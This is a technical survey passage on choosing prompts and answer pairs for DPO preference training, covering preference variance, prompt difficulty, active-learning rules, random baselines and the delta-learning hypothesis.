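A pilot on randomly drawn pairs shows whether training is worth the effort. The trainer then has to decide which prompts to train on and, if labels cost money, which pairs of answers to send to annotators. No labels exist at that point, so the trainer has to base these decisions on samples from the starting model and the scores a reward model gives them.

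### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, proposed a score for prompts that needs no labels. Draw two answers to a prompt independently and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the first is preferred. Preference variance is the variance of that probability:

$$\text{PVar}[x] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_{ij}-\tfrac12)^2\big]$$

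The mean is always one half, because swapping the two answers turns $p$ into $1-p$. To estimate the score, Guo and colleagues sample $n$ answers (five in their experiments), score each with a reward model and average over all pairs:

$$\widehat{\text{PVar}}[x] = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(\sigma(r_i-r_j)-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

The result is 0 when all the answers tie and can't exceed 0.25. Here are two invented prompts with four answers each:

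| Rewards | Gaps within the six pairs | Preference variance | Cube root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 0 once, 0.1 four times, 0.2 once | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| −2, −2, 2, 2 | 0 twice, 4 four times | 0.155 | 0.54 |

In the second row, a reward gap of 4 gives a preference probability of 0.982, which is 0.482 above one half. Squaring that difference gives 0.232, and four of the six pairs have this gap. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the first prompt's rewards by ten would raise its preference variance to 0.060, so scores from two reward models are comparable only if their scales match.

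### The cube-root bound

Guo and colleagues proved that the DPO gradient for a prompt has norm at most $C\cdot\text{PVar}^{1/3}$, where $C$ grows with beta, the length of the answers and the sensitivity of the model's token scores to its parameters. The proof splits pairs by whether $p$ lies within a threshold $c$ of one half. Pairs within the threshold have nearly the same weight, so the gradients of two independently drawn answers nearly cancel on average, leaving at most a multiple of $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining pairs make up at most $\text{PVar}/c^2$ of the total. The sum $c+\text{PVar}/c^2$ is smallest at $c=(2\,\text{PVar})^{1/3}$, which gives the cube root.

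The bound is loose. The second prompt in the table has nearly 190 times the preference variance of the first, but its ceiling is only 5.7 times as high, and a high ceiling doesn't guarantee a large gradient.

The theorem also fails to describe the start of training. It computes $p$ from the policy's implicit rewards and draws the chosen and rejected answers independently, so it doesn't use the labels. Before the first update, every implicit reward is zero, so the preference variance is zero for every prompt. This implies that DPO can't learn anything, but it does learn from its first step.

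Putting the labels back repairs the argument. Suppose raters prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $q$, while the policy's implicit margin gives $p$. Averaged over the possible labels, the weight on the gradient difference is

$$q(1-p)-(1-q)p = q-p$$

At the start $p$ is one half, so the average weight is $q-\tfrac12$. The mean square of this weight over pairs is the preference variance computed from the raters' preferences. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of the first average gradient is at most beta times the square root of that variance times the typical length of the gradient difference. Single pairs from a low-variance prompt still produce full-sized updates, but their labels are close to coin flips, so the updates largely cancel. With one pair per prompt, most of what remains is noise.

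This is a reason to use an external reward model in place of the raters, as Guo and colleagues do in practice. They justify it differently, with a second theorem that adds three error terms to the bound: the disagreement between the implicit and external rewards, the reward model's errors, and the policy's drift during training. That theorem guarantees little, because a disagreement of 0.125 on a single answer adds 0.25 to the bound, which is the largest value preference variance can take.

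### The link to reward variance

The idea came from work on reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over a policy's answers to one prompt. It equals half the mean of $d^2$, where $d$ is the gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers. For small gaps, $\sigma(d)-\tfrac12$ is close to $d/4$, so preference variance is about one eighth of reward variance. For large gaps, preference variance levels off while reward variance keeps growing.

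Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. Training can therefore be slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores were more spread out.

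The slow-teaching result doesn't carry over directly to DPO, because DPO discards the size of the gap once a pair has a label. They also found that the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. This is more useful for choosing prompts, because it means a trainer should recompute preference variance for each new starting model.

### Training on high-variance prompts

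Guo and colleagues split two prompt collections by preference variance and trained on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. A reward model picked the best and worst of the sampled answers as the chosen and rejected ones. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Model | Prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
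| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so most of these differences could individually be noise. But the top half also beat the random half on Arena-Hard in all four settings, by 1.2 to 2.4 points, so a small real advantage is likely.

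Choosing prompts by preference variance also worked better than choosing them by the largest reward gap between any two answers. The two rules differ when one answer is an outlier. Rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 have the same largest gap as 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4, but their preference variances are 0.09 and 0.14. Across two datasets and three reward models, preference variance led by 0.4 to 2.1 points on the length-controlled measure. Guo and colleagues write that the lead widens with their smallest reward model, but on this measure it was largest with the middle-sized model on both datasets.

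The most striking result used UltraFeedback's original labels, which the paper calls human although GPT-4 supplied them. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance gave a raw win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full set. With length control, the lead was larger, at 34.3% to 32.5%. The paper has no run on a random 10%, so the result shows that a tenth of the data was enough, but not that the selection was the reason. The variance was also computed from Llama's own answers, while the training pairs came from UltraFeedback's pool of other models.

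### High variance means easy pairs

A prompt gets a high score only if many pairs of its answers are easy to tell apart. The relation to label information, introduced earlier as $p(1-p)$, is exact. Using the reward model's probabilities for $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] = \tfrac14-\text{PVar}[x]$$

Selecting prompts with high preference variance therefore means selecting those whose labels are most predictable on average. In the earlier table, the average label information is 0.249 for the prompt with near-ties and 0.095 for the one with clear winners.

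A label that the reward model can predict can still be good for training, because DPO trains the policy, which may not have learned that preference. But if the reward model is reliable on those prompts, paying a person to confirm its predictions is wasteful.

The training curves fit this reading. Loss fell fastest and the implicit margin grew most on the top half. Easily separated pairs would produce the same curves whether or not the model's writing improved, although Guo and colleagues take them as a sign of more effective learning.

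"Uncertainty" also needs a careful definition. Entropy measures how spread out a model's answers are, not how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. A model asked to name a cat may give a different answer every time, so entropy is high, but raters hardly care which name it gives and the pairs are near-ties. A model asked whether 91 is prime may waver between only two answers. Entropy over final answers is then low, but the preference is clear because one answer is wrong.

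A near-tie can arise because raters disagree about the answers or because the reward model hasn't learned what raters want. More labels help only in the second case, and preference variance can't distinguish the two.

### When prompts are too hard

Preference variance also ignores how good the answers are. Rewards of −8, −8, −4 and −4 give the same score as −2, −2, 2 and 2, although all the answers to the first prompt may be poor. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, tested whether this matters. In self-play training, the model writes all the answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst to form a pair. Xiao and colleagues counted a prompt as harder when the mean reward of ten sampled answers was lower.

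They trained on the hardest quarter of the UltraFeedback prompts and compared the result with training on equally many prompts drawn from the rest. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, were:

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
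| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts still improved every model. They hurt results only when mixed with the other prompts. For Tulu and Mistral, training on the full set gave slightly worse results than training without the hardest quarter. The gap almost vanished for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was the strongest model before training.

Xiao and colleagues tried several ways to make the hard prompts useful to Tulu, whose win rate with the full set was 34.4%:

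- Ordering the prompts from easy to hard gave 33.8%.
- Drawing 20 answers instead of 5 for the hardest fifth, to find better chosen answers, gave 33.6%.
- Taking the chosen answers from Llama 3 70B left the result at 34.4% for the hardest fifth, but lowered it to 26.1% for the hardest two fifths.

They conclude that the model's capacity is the obstacle. However, answers from the 70B model are off-policy, which may cause separate problems and could also explain the last result.

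Discarding hard prompts worked better. Tulu reached 36.9% without the hardest 30% of prompts, compared with 33.5% when a random 30% were discarded. Discarding the hardest half improved Mistral's score by 1.8 points over the full set. Xiao and colleagues suggest tuning the discarded share on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2. Tulu's 30% was the best of the shares they tried on that benchmark, so its gain is probably somewhat inflated. On Arena-Hard, the two models gained only 0.6 and 0.5 points over the full set.

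Mean reward is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can give low scores to a whole class of prompts for reasons unrelated to quality. Preference variance doesn't have this problem because an offset shared by all of a prompt's answers cancels. Some evidence does support mean reward. It ranked prompts similarly for Tulu and Llama, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but the same reward model scored both, so part of the similarity may come from its offsets. Xiao and colleagues also report that a second reward model gave similar assessments.

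### Weighting prompts near 50% success

Where answers are right or wrong, the success rate avoids the problem of offsets. Bai, Zeng and Zhu (2026), in *Aligning Medical Vision Language Models at the Capability Boundary*, used it to train a model that answers questions about medical images. Their method, MedCBR, draws 16 answers to each question and keeps the question only if between 20% and 80% are correct. It then multiplies the DPO loss by

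$$w(p) = 1-2\,|p-0.5|$$

The weight is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.7 at 35% and 0.4 at either edge of the band. Sixteen samples were enough to sort the questions reliably. Of the questions that fell in at least one of the bands based on 16 and 128 samples, more than 92% fell in both.

For each question, MedCBR pairs the correct and incorrect answer that share the longest opening. The gradients of the shared tokens cancel, so the update depends only on the tokens after the reasoning diverges.

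This stage raised Qwen2.5 VL 7B's average accuracy on six medical benchmarks from 51.5% to 57.9%. Removing one component at a time gave:

| Version | Average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full first stage | 57.9 | – |
| Without the 20–80% band | 56.3 | 1.6 |
| Random correct and incorrect answers as pairs | 56.7 | 1.2 |
| Same weight for every pair | 57.4 | 0.5 |

Most of the improvement remained in all three versions, so it came largely from simply training on correct and incorrect answers. The band mattered more than the weight, which suggests that excluding near-certain successes and failures is more important than finding prompts at exactly 50%. This is convenient because the theoretical gain peaks at a success rate that depends on beta and is often below one half. The evidence comes from one model in one field, and each question has a verified answer.

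If a reward model gives every correct answer one score and every wrong answer another, preference variance is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. It therefore peaks at 50%, where boundary prompts lie. In this case, a boundary prompt supplies easy pairs even though the model's success on it is uncertain.

### Entropy and margin rules

Active learning uses the current model to choose which unlabelled examples to label. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applies it to DPO in a loop. In each round, the current model writes pairs of answers to a large batch of prompts, and a rule ranks the pairs. A labeller judges the top-ranked pairs, and the trainer then reruns DPO from the starting model on every label collected so far.

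They tested two rules and a combination. The entropy rule prefers prompts with spread-out answers and estimates entropy from $N$ samples as

$$H \approx -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x)$$

Long answers raise the entropy estimate even when each token is fairly predictable, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. The margin rule selects pairs with the largest absolute implicit margin, where the model is most certain of its ranking. The combined rule selects prompts by entropy, then pairs by margin.

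Muldrew and colleagues make the counterintuitive choice of pairs on which the model is most certain, because the DPO gradient puts a large weight on a pair when a confident ranking turns out to be wrong. With a margin of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the model is wrong and 0.05 if it is right. The average weight therefore exceeds the 0.5 of a zero-margin pair only if the model is wrong on more than half of such pairs. For the average squared weight, which label information depends on, the threshold is 27%. Both thresholds are well above the 5% of such pairs that a well-calibrated model would get wrong.

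The rule can therefore help only while the implicit rewards are badly wrong, which Muldrew and colleagues expect early in training. It can't help in the first round, when every margin is zero. Across models of about 1 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the labeller, their selection method raised win rates by 1 to 6% on average.

Ranking pairs one at a time may also fill the top of the list with near-copies. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found this when using a simple uncertainty rule to train preference models. Its method rewards variety among the selected prompts as well as uncertainty, and it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets.

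### Gradient-based uncertainty

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, built variety into the measure of uncertainty itself. For each candidate pair, they compute $\varphi$, the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards. This is the direction in which a label on the pair would push the model. They then choose the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{\varphi^{\top}V^{-1}\varphi}$$

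where the matrix $V$ accumulates $\varphi\varphi^{\top}$ for every pair already selected. Suppose a model has only two parameters, $V$ starts as the identity matrix, and the first three selected pairs all have $\varphi=(1,0)$. $V$ now has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair in the same direction scores 0.5, while a pair with $\varphi=(0,1)$ scores 1 and goes next.

The theory behind this measure concerns very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues argue that it extends to language models. To make the computation feasible, they take gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They then scale each gradient to unit length so that the length of an answer doesn't determine the selection.

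Lin and colleagues labelled 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs in each round. ActiveDPO gave the highest average rewards with Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on summarisation and long-form question answering. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well with Gemma but worse than random choice with Llama 2. Lin and colleagues explain that as training progresses, more of the pairs with large margins are ones the model already ranks correctly.

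A reward model supplied both the labels and the evaluation rewards, so these results show efficient learning of that model's preferences. Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform similarly on very noisy data and with larger models.

One of their side experiments supports choosing data separately for each model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2B on different data, then trained both on each of three preference sets. The preference set that produced the highest win rate for one copy produced the lowest for the other.

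### Designing the comparisons in advance

ActiveDPO needs labels in many small rounds, but annotation teams often work through one large batch. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore chooses all the comparisons before labelling begins. Its method generates more answers per prompt than the labelling budget allows to be compared, and looks for the best way to spread $n$ labels over the possible pairs.

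Their criterion combines two matrices. $\Sigma_D$ measures how much a labelling plan $D$ reveals about each direction in parameter space, and $I$ measures how much each direction affects what the policy writes. The shortfall from the best possible policy is at most a constant times

$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big)$$

and no method of learning from the same labels can improve on this by more than a constant factor on average. (The exact result uses a pseudoinverse, which handles directions that no comparison can reveal.)

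Suppose one direction matters four times as much as another, and the plan gives a share $a$ of its information to the first and $1-a$ to the second. The trace is then $4/a+1/(1-a)$. An equal split gives 10, while the best plan has $a=2/3$ and gives 9. D-optimal design, a standard alternative, maximises the determinant of $\Sigma_D$, here $a(1-a)$. It would split the labels equally, because the determinant doesn't account for how each direction affects the policy.

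The ideal plan depends on the unknown best policy, so Han and colleagues use the starting model instead and prove that this loses little if the two are close. In simulations with linear features, their design reduced the shortfall by 58 to 61% compared with a version of ActiveDPO restricted to a single batch. That restriction removes the adaptivity ActiveDPO relies on. Choosing the starting model's most likely answers for comparison worked poorly.

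The tests on language models used GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, which are both small and old. With GPT-2 and 175 labels, the design produced film reviews with more positive sentiment at the same distance from the reference model. With Pythia, it did better than an arbitrary choice of 80,400 pairs from a pool of 160,800.

The guarantees depend on conditions that hold only approximately for a large network. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gets cleaner guarantees by freezing the language model and training only a linear reward function on its features. DPO changes the features as it trains, so those guarantees don't apply to it.

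### Random choice as the baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection in online DPO, where the current model generates new answers throughout training. The active method used Muldrew and colleagues' combination of entropy and margin. Both methods had the same number of labels and training steps.

The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction-following. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, through Beaver, which specialises in safety, and the stronger Skywork, to three sizes of GPT-5. Each judge supplied the labels and also measured the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model. Seven standard benchmarks tracked general ability. These are some of the harmlessness results, averaged over three seeds:

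| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5 | 78.5 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 72.7 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9 | 61.5 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
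| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7 | 96.5 | −11.5 | −0.9 |

With the two stronger judges, random selection matched or beat active selection on win rate. It also took 8.95 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 180.93 seconds for active selection. With GPT-5 mini, active selection preserved slightly more general ability but won less often. This may be because, under the margin rule, confident pairs that the model already ranks correctly produce small updates, so the model changes less.

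The exception is when training is fragile. With Gemma 2B and the Beaver or DeBERTa judge, some runs using random selection collapsed and lost much of their general ability, but active selection avoided this. Oh and colleagues describe the gaps as much smaller for stronger models, but Llama 3.2 3B collapsed in the same way under DeBERTa. Results also differed greatly between seeds, which the averages hide. The benchmark change for Gemma under Beaver had a standard deviation of 15.9 points.

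The win rate can be misleading. In one Gemma run, 15 of 16 sampled answers were empty after 300 steps and all were empty after 500, yet the win rate under the Beaver judge was still above 70%. A better judge or stopping early would address that failure more directly than a selection rule that happens to slow it down.

The study covers one active rule, two datasets and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its rule selects confident rankings, so the result is weak evidence about selecting near-ties and no evidence about gradient-based or designed comparisons. Those methods did best with very few labels. With thousands of labels, a random sample already covers most of the useful directions.

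The twentyfold difference in time also matters less when people do the labelling, because an extra 172 seconds on one GPU is short compared with an hour of a radiologist's time. It matters much more when a reward model provides the labels instantly.

### Dividing a label budget

For most projects, a random sample of prompts is the best default, and any selection rule should beat it with the same number of labels and training steps. Removing prompts on which all sampled answers tie is a low-risk first filter, provided the grader can detect an answer with a planted error. Whether to remove the hardest prompts as well depends on the model, so a pilot should test whether doing so helps.

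A reliable reward model can label the pairs with wide gaps while people check a small sample. Most of the human labels can then go to pairs where the reward model is close to a tie or two reward models disagree. If the budget covers only a few hundred labels, it makes sense to spread them over dissimilar pairs. This division follows from calculating how much information each label provides, but no trial has tested it from start to finish.

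Buying two independent labels for some randomly drawn pairs shows whether the remaining uncertainty is worth paying to resolve. If each rater prefers the first answer with probability $q$, two raters agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2 = \tfrac12+2\big(q-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

Averaged over pairs, agreement is one half plus twice the raters' preference variance. Agreement of 65% implies a variance of 0.075, with a standard error of about 0.012 if 400 pairs have two labels each. If the reward model's estimate for the same prompts is much higher, the model is more confident than the raters' agreement warrants. If agreement on the near-ties is barely above 50%, the raters have little or no shared preference to measure, and the money is better spent on labelling other prompts.

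## Building a pair from the available answers

Once the prompts are chosen, a trainer usually has several answers to each one, written by the model itself, by other models or by people. Five answers to a prompt allow ten pairs, and 200 answers allow 19,900. Researchers disagree about which pairs to use. Some think that how much the model improves depends mostly on the quality of the chosen answer. Others think the model can improve as long as one answer is better than the other, even if both are worse than what it can already write. This view is called delta learning.

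### The optimum for two sources of answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data. Suppose the chosen answers to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, a pair with $a$ chosen occurs with probability $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and the reverse pair with probability $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when the implicit margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, which gives

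$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The result doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. If beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the optimum is $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve.

With other sources, however, the same formula supports delta learning, since it allows a model to improve on both of its sources. For example, a prompt might have one better and one worse answer. The model in training gives the better answer 80% of the time, the source of the chosen answers 60% and the source of the rejected answers 50%. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers would lower the model's rate towards 60%. DPO at a beta of 1 multiplies the model's odds of 4 to 1 by 1.5, which raises its success rate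 to 86%. At a beta of 0.1 the factor is $1.5^{10}\approx 58$, and the optimum is above 99%.

The chosen answer in a pair also matters. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed a single training step in an idealised model where each answer's probability moves separately. In this model, an answer becomes more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy predicts. Before the first update, the policy gives each answer an even chance of winning any comparison, so a good answer that is compared only with better ones loses probability. An answer that never appears in a comparison gets no training signal. In a real network, answers share parameters, and when Kim and colleagues trained on one pair, an answer similar to the chosen one also became more likely.

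### Evidence for the quality of the chosen answer

Pan and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open instruction-tuned model, on UltraFeedback prompts. Each prompt had five answers, which a reward model sorted into tiers. Before DPO the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%. Afterwards it was:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
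| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. But a weaker chosen answer also narrows the gap to the worst one, so we can't tell from the table whether the larger change came from the chosen answer's quality or from the gap.

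A further experiment can. Pan and colleagues raised the scores of both answers together, which left the external reward gap almost unchanged. The win rate rose by 8.7 points in pairs with a large gap and 7.1 in pairs with a small one. They then kept exactly the same chosen answers and widened the gap by swapping in worse rejected ones, which added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. For each point of reward, better answers were worth 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate and a wider gap 0.3 to 0.9. (The paper also reports a gain of 3.0 to 4.6 points from a wider gap at constant chosen quality, but the chosen answers in that comparison differ by 0.6 to 1.4 points of reward.)

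Pan and colleagues also proved that DPO comes close to supervised fine-tuning when the chosen answers are fixed and the current model keeps generating the rejected ones. If beta is small, every pair has a weight near one half. The rejected answers' contributions then cancel, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples. This leaves only the push towards the chosen answers, with a mild penalty for leaving the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen answers, so most of the gain in these experiments came from imitating good answers.

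### Learning from two weak models

DPO can improve a model even when fine-tuning on the chosen answers makes it worse, so imitation of those answers can't explain the gain. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. The model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs.

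An artificial example shows how far a model can extrapolate. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. It had learned to write more headings, but not when to stop. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 1.1.

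The main experiment used the same Tulu 3 8B SFT model as Pan and colleagues. The official Tulu 3 recipe collects answers from 22 models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and pays about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues replaced all of this with one rule: the answer from Qwen2.5 3B is chosen and the answer from Qwen2.5 1.5B is rejected. These are averages over 11 benchmarks:

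| Model or training data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, source of the chosen answers | 57.5 | 17.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, before DPO | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| After DPO, Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| After DPO, Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| After DPO, official Tulu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 32.8 |
| After DPO, Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |

The trained model scored twice as high on AlpacaEval 2 as the model that wrote its chosen answers, so the quality of the chosen answers does not set an upper limit on how good the trained model can be.

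Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, with GPT-4o scoring the answers from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped until the model that wrote them was about as strong as the student, but added little after that. Two pairings made the student worse, those with the 72B model's answers chosen and either the 32B or the 14B model's rejected. The 32B and 14B models were both much stronger than the student, so DPO was probably teaching it to avoid good answers, as the single-step analysis would predict.

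### The argument from logistic regression

Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning works in a simple classifier. Each input is a random vector with $d$ dimensions, and its true label depends on which side of a plane it falls on. A model is a unit vector $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of its angle to the true vector $\theta^*$. Accuracy is perfect when $\alpha$ is 1 and no better than guessing when $\alpha$ is 0.

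The student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$. On average, this moves it in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$. A small step in that direction changes the student's cosine at the rate

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle \theta_0^{\perp},\,(\theta_c-\theta_r)^{\perp}\rangle$$

where $\perp$ marks the part of a vector at right angles to $\theta^*$, which is to say its errors. The first term is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however weak both are. The second term does harm only if the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles.

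For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the first term is 0.096. The typical size of the second is $0.59/\sqrt d$, or 0.19 in ten dimensions and 0.013 in 2,000. The theorem guarantees that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Training for too long still harms the student, because it eventually learns the teachers' errors.

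The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but two language models can differ systematically, for example in how long their answers are.

### When one pair of models leaves a signature

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examined this weakness. Let $f$ be a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as the use of bullet points, and let $p_f$ be the share of a model's answers that have it. If one model writes every chosen answer and another every rejected answer, then guessing the label from $f$ alone succeeds with probability

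$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big|p_f(\theta_c)-p_f(\theta_r)\big|$$

Suppose the chosen answer always comes from the stronger model and the rejected answer from the weaker one. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points predict the label 75% of the time, and more data doesn't reduce this. If a judge instead picks the better answer in each pair, the stronger model might win 70% of the time, regardless of bullet points. The average difference in bullet-point use between chosen and rejected answers then drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and the accuracy of predicting the label from bullet points drops to 60%. With many models supplying both chosen and rejected answers, that accuracy can fall close to 50%.

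Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, which contains judged answers from many models, and replaced the answers with ones from fixed pairs of models, such as Qwen3 4B's answer preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other small models also improved with the original data, but with the Qwen3 pair, three got worse and three gained little or nothing.

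The fixed pairs were easier to learn, with reward accuracy about 27 percentage points higher during training, but benchmark results didn't show the same advantage. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% for the chosen answers in the original data. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference and also did badly. In answers to school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could still distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. For two generator pairs, it ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% and 100% of the time.

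Using answers from nine models, ordered by benchmark scores without a judge, improved the average for three of four students. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The results were still well below those from the judged data. Curci and colleagues never removed the formatting differences, so the evidence that these differences caused the failure is indirect.

Huang and Goyal (2025) test the labels more cleanly in *DCRM*. They paired one answer from Gemma 2 9B with one from Mistral 7B and trained Llama 3.2 1B on the pairs. When a reward model chose the better answer in each pair, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 14.2% to 20.0%. When Gemma's answer was always the chosen one, it fell to 10.3%. Both runs used the same pairs, but the labels differed on about 30% of them. By contrast, Geng and colleagues' size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling their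 data with GPT-4o didn't improve the average. Geng and colleagues' two models also came from one family, which probably made them more alike in style.

These studies used different students and generators, so they don't overturn the original result, but they do show that the size rule is unreliable outside the conditions in which it first worked. Olmo 3's developers used the rule alongside judged pairs and, according to Curci and colleagues, found that the two kinds of data complement each other.

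### Where the accounts disagree

Comparing the experiments resolves much of the dispute. Pan and colleagues found that widening an already clear gap between the chosen and rejected answers adds little, and the plateau that Geng and colleagues observed implies the same. Both groups also found that very weak chosen answers reduce the gain.

The two studies disagree about how much it helps to use chosen answers that are better than the student's own. Pan and colleagues' win rate kept rising with the quality of the chosen answers, whereas Geng and colleagues saw hardly any further benefit. The choice of benchmark explains part of the difference. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge rewards a good style of answer. When they kept a constant large gap between chosen and rejected answers, the win rate rose by 8.7 points, but accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 0.7 points.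 Most of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks have known answers. A trainer who wants better chat answers therefore has more reason to pay for excellent chosen answers than one who wants better mathematics.

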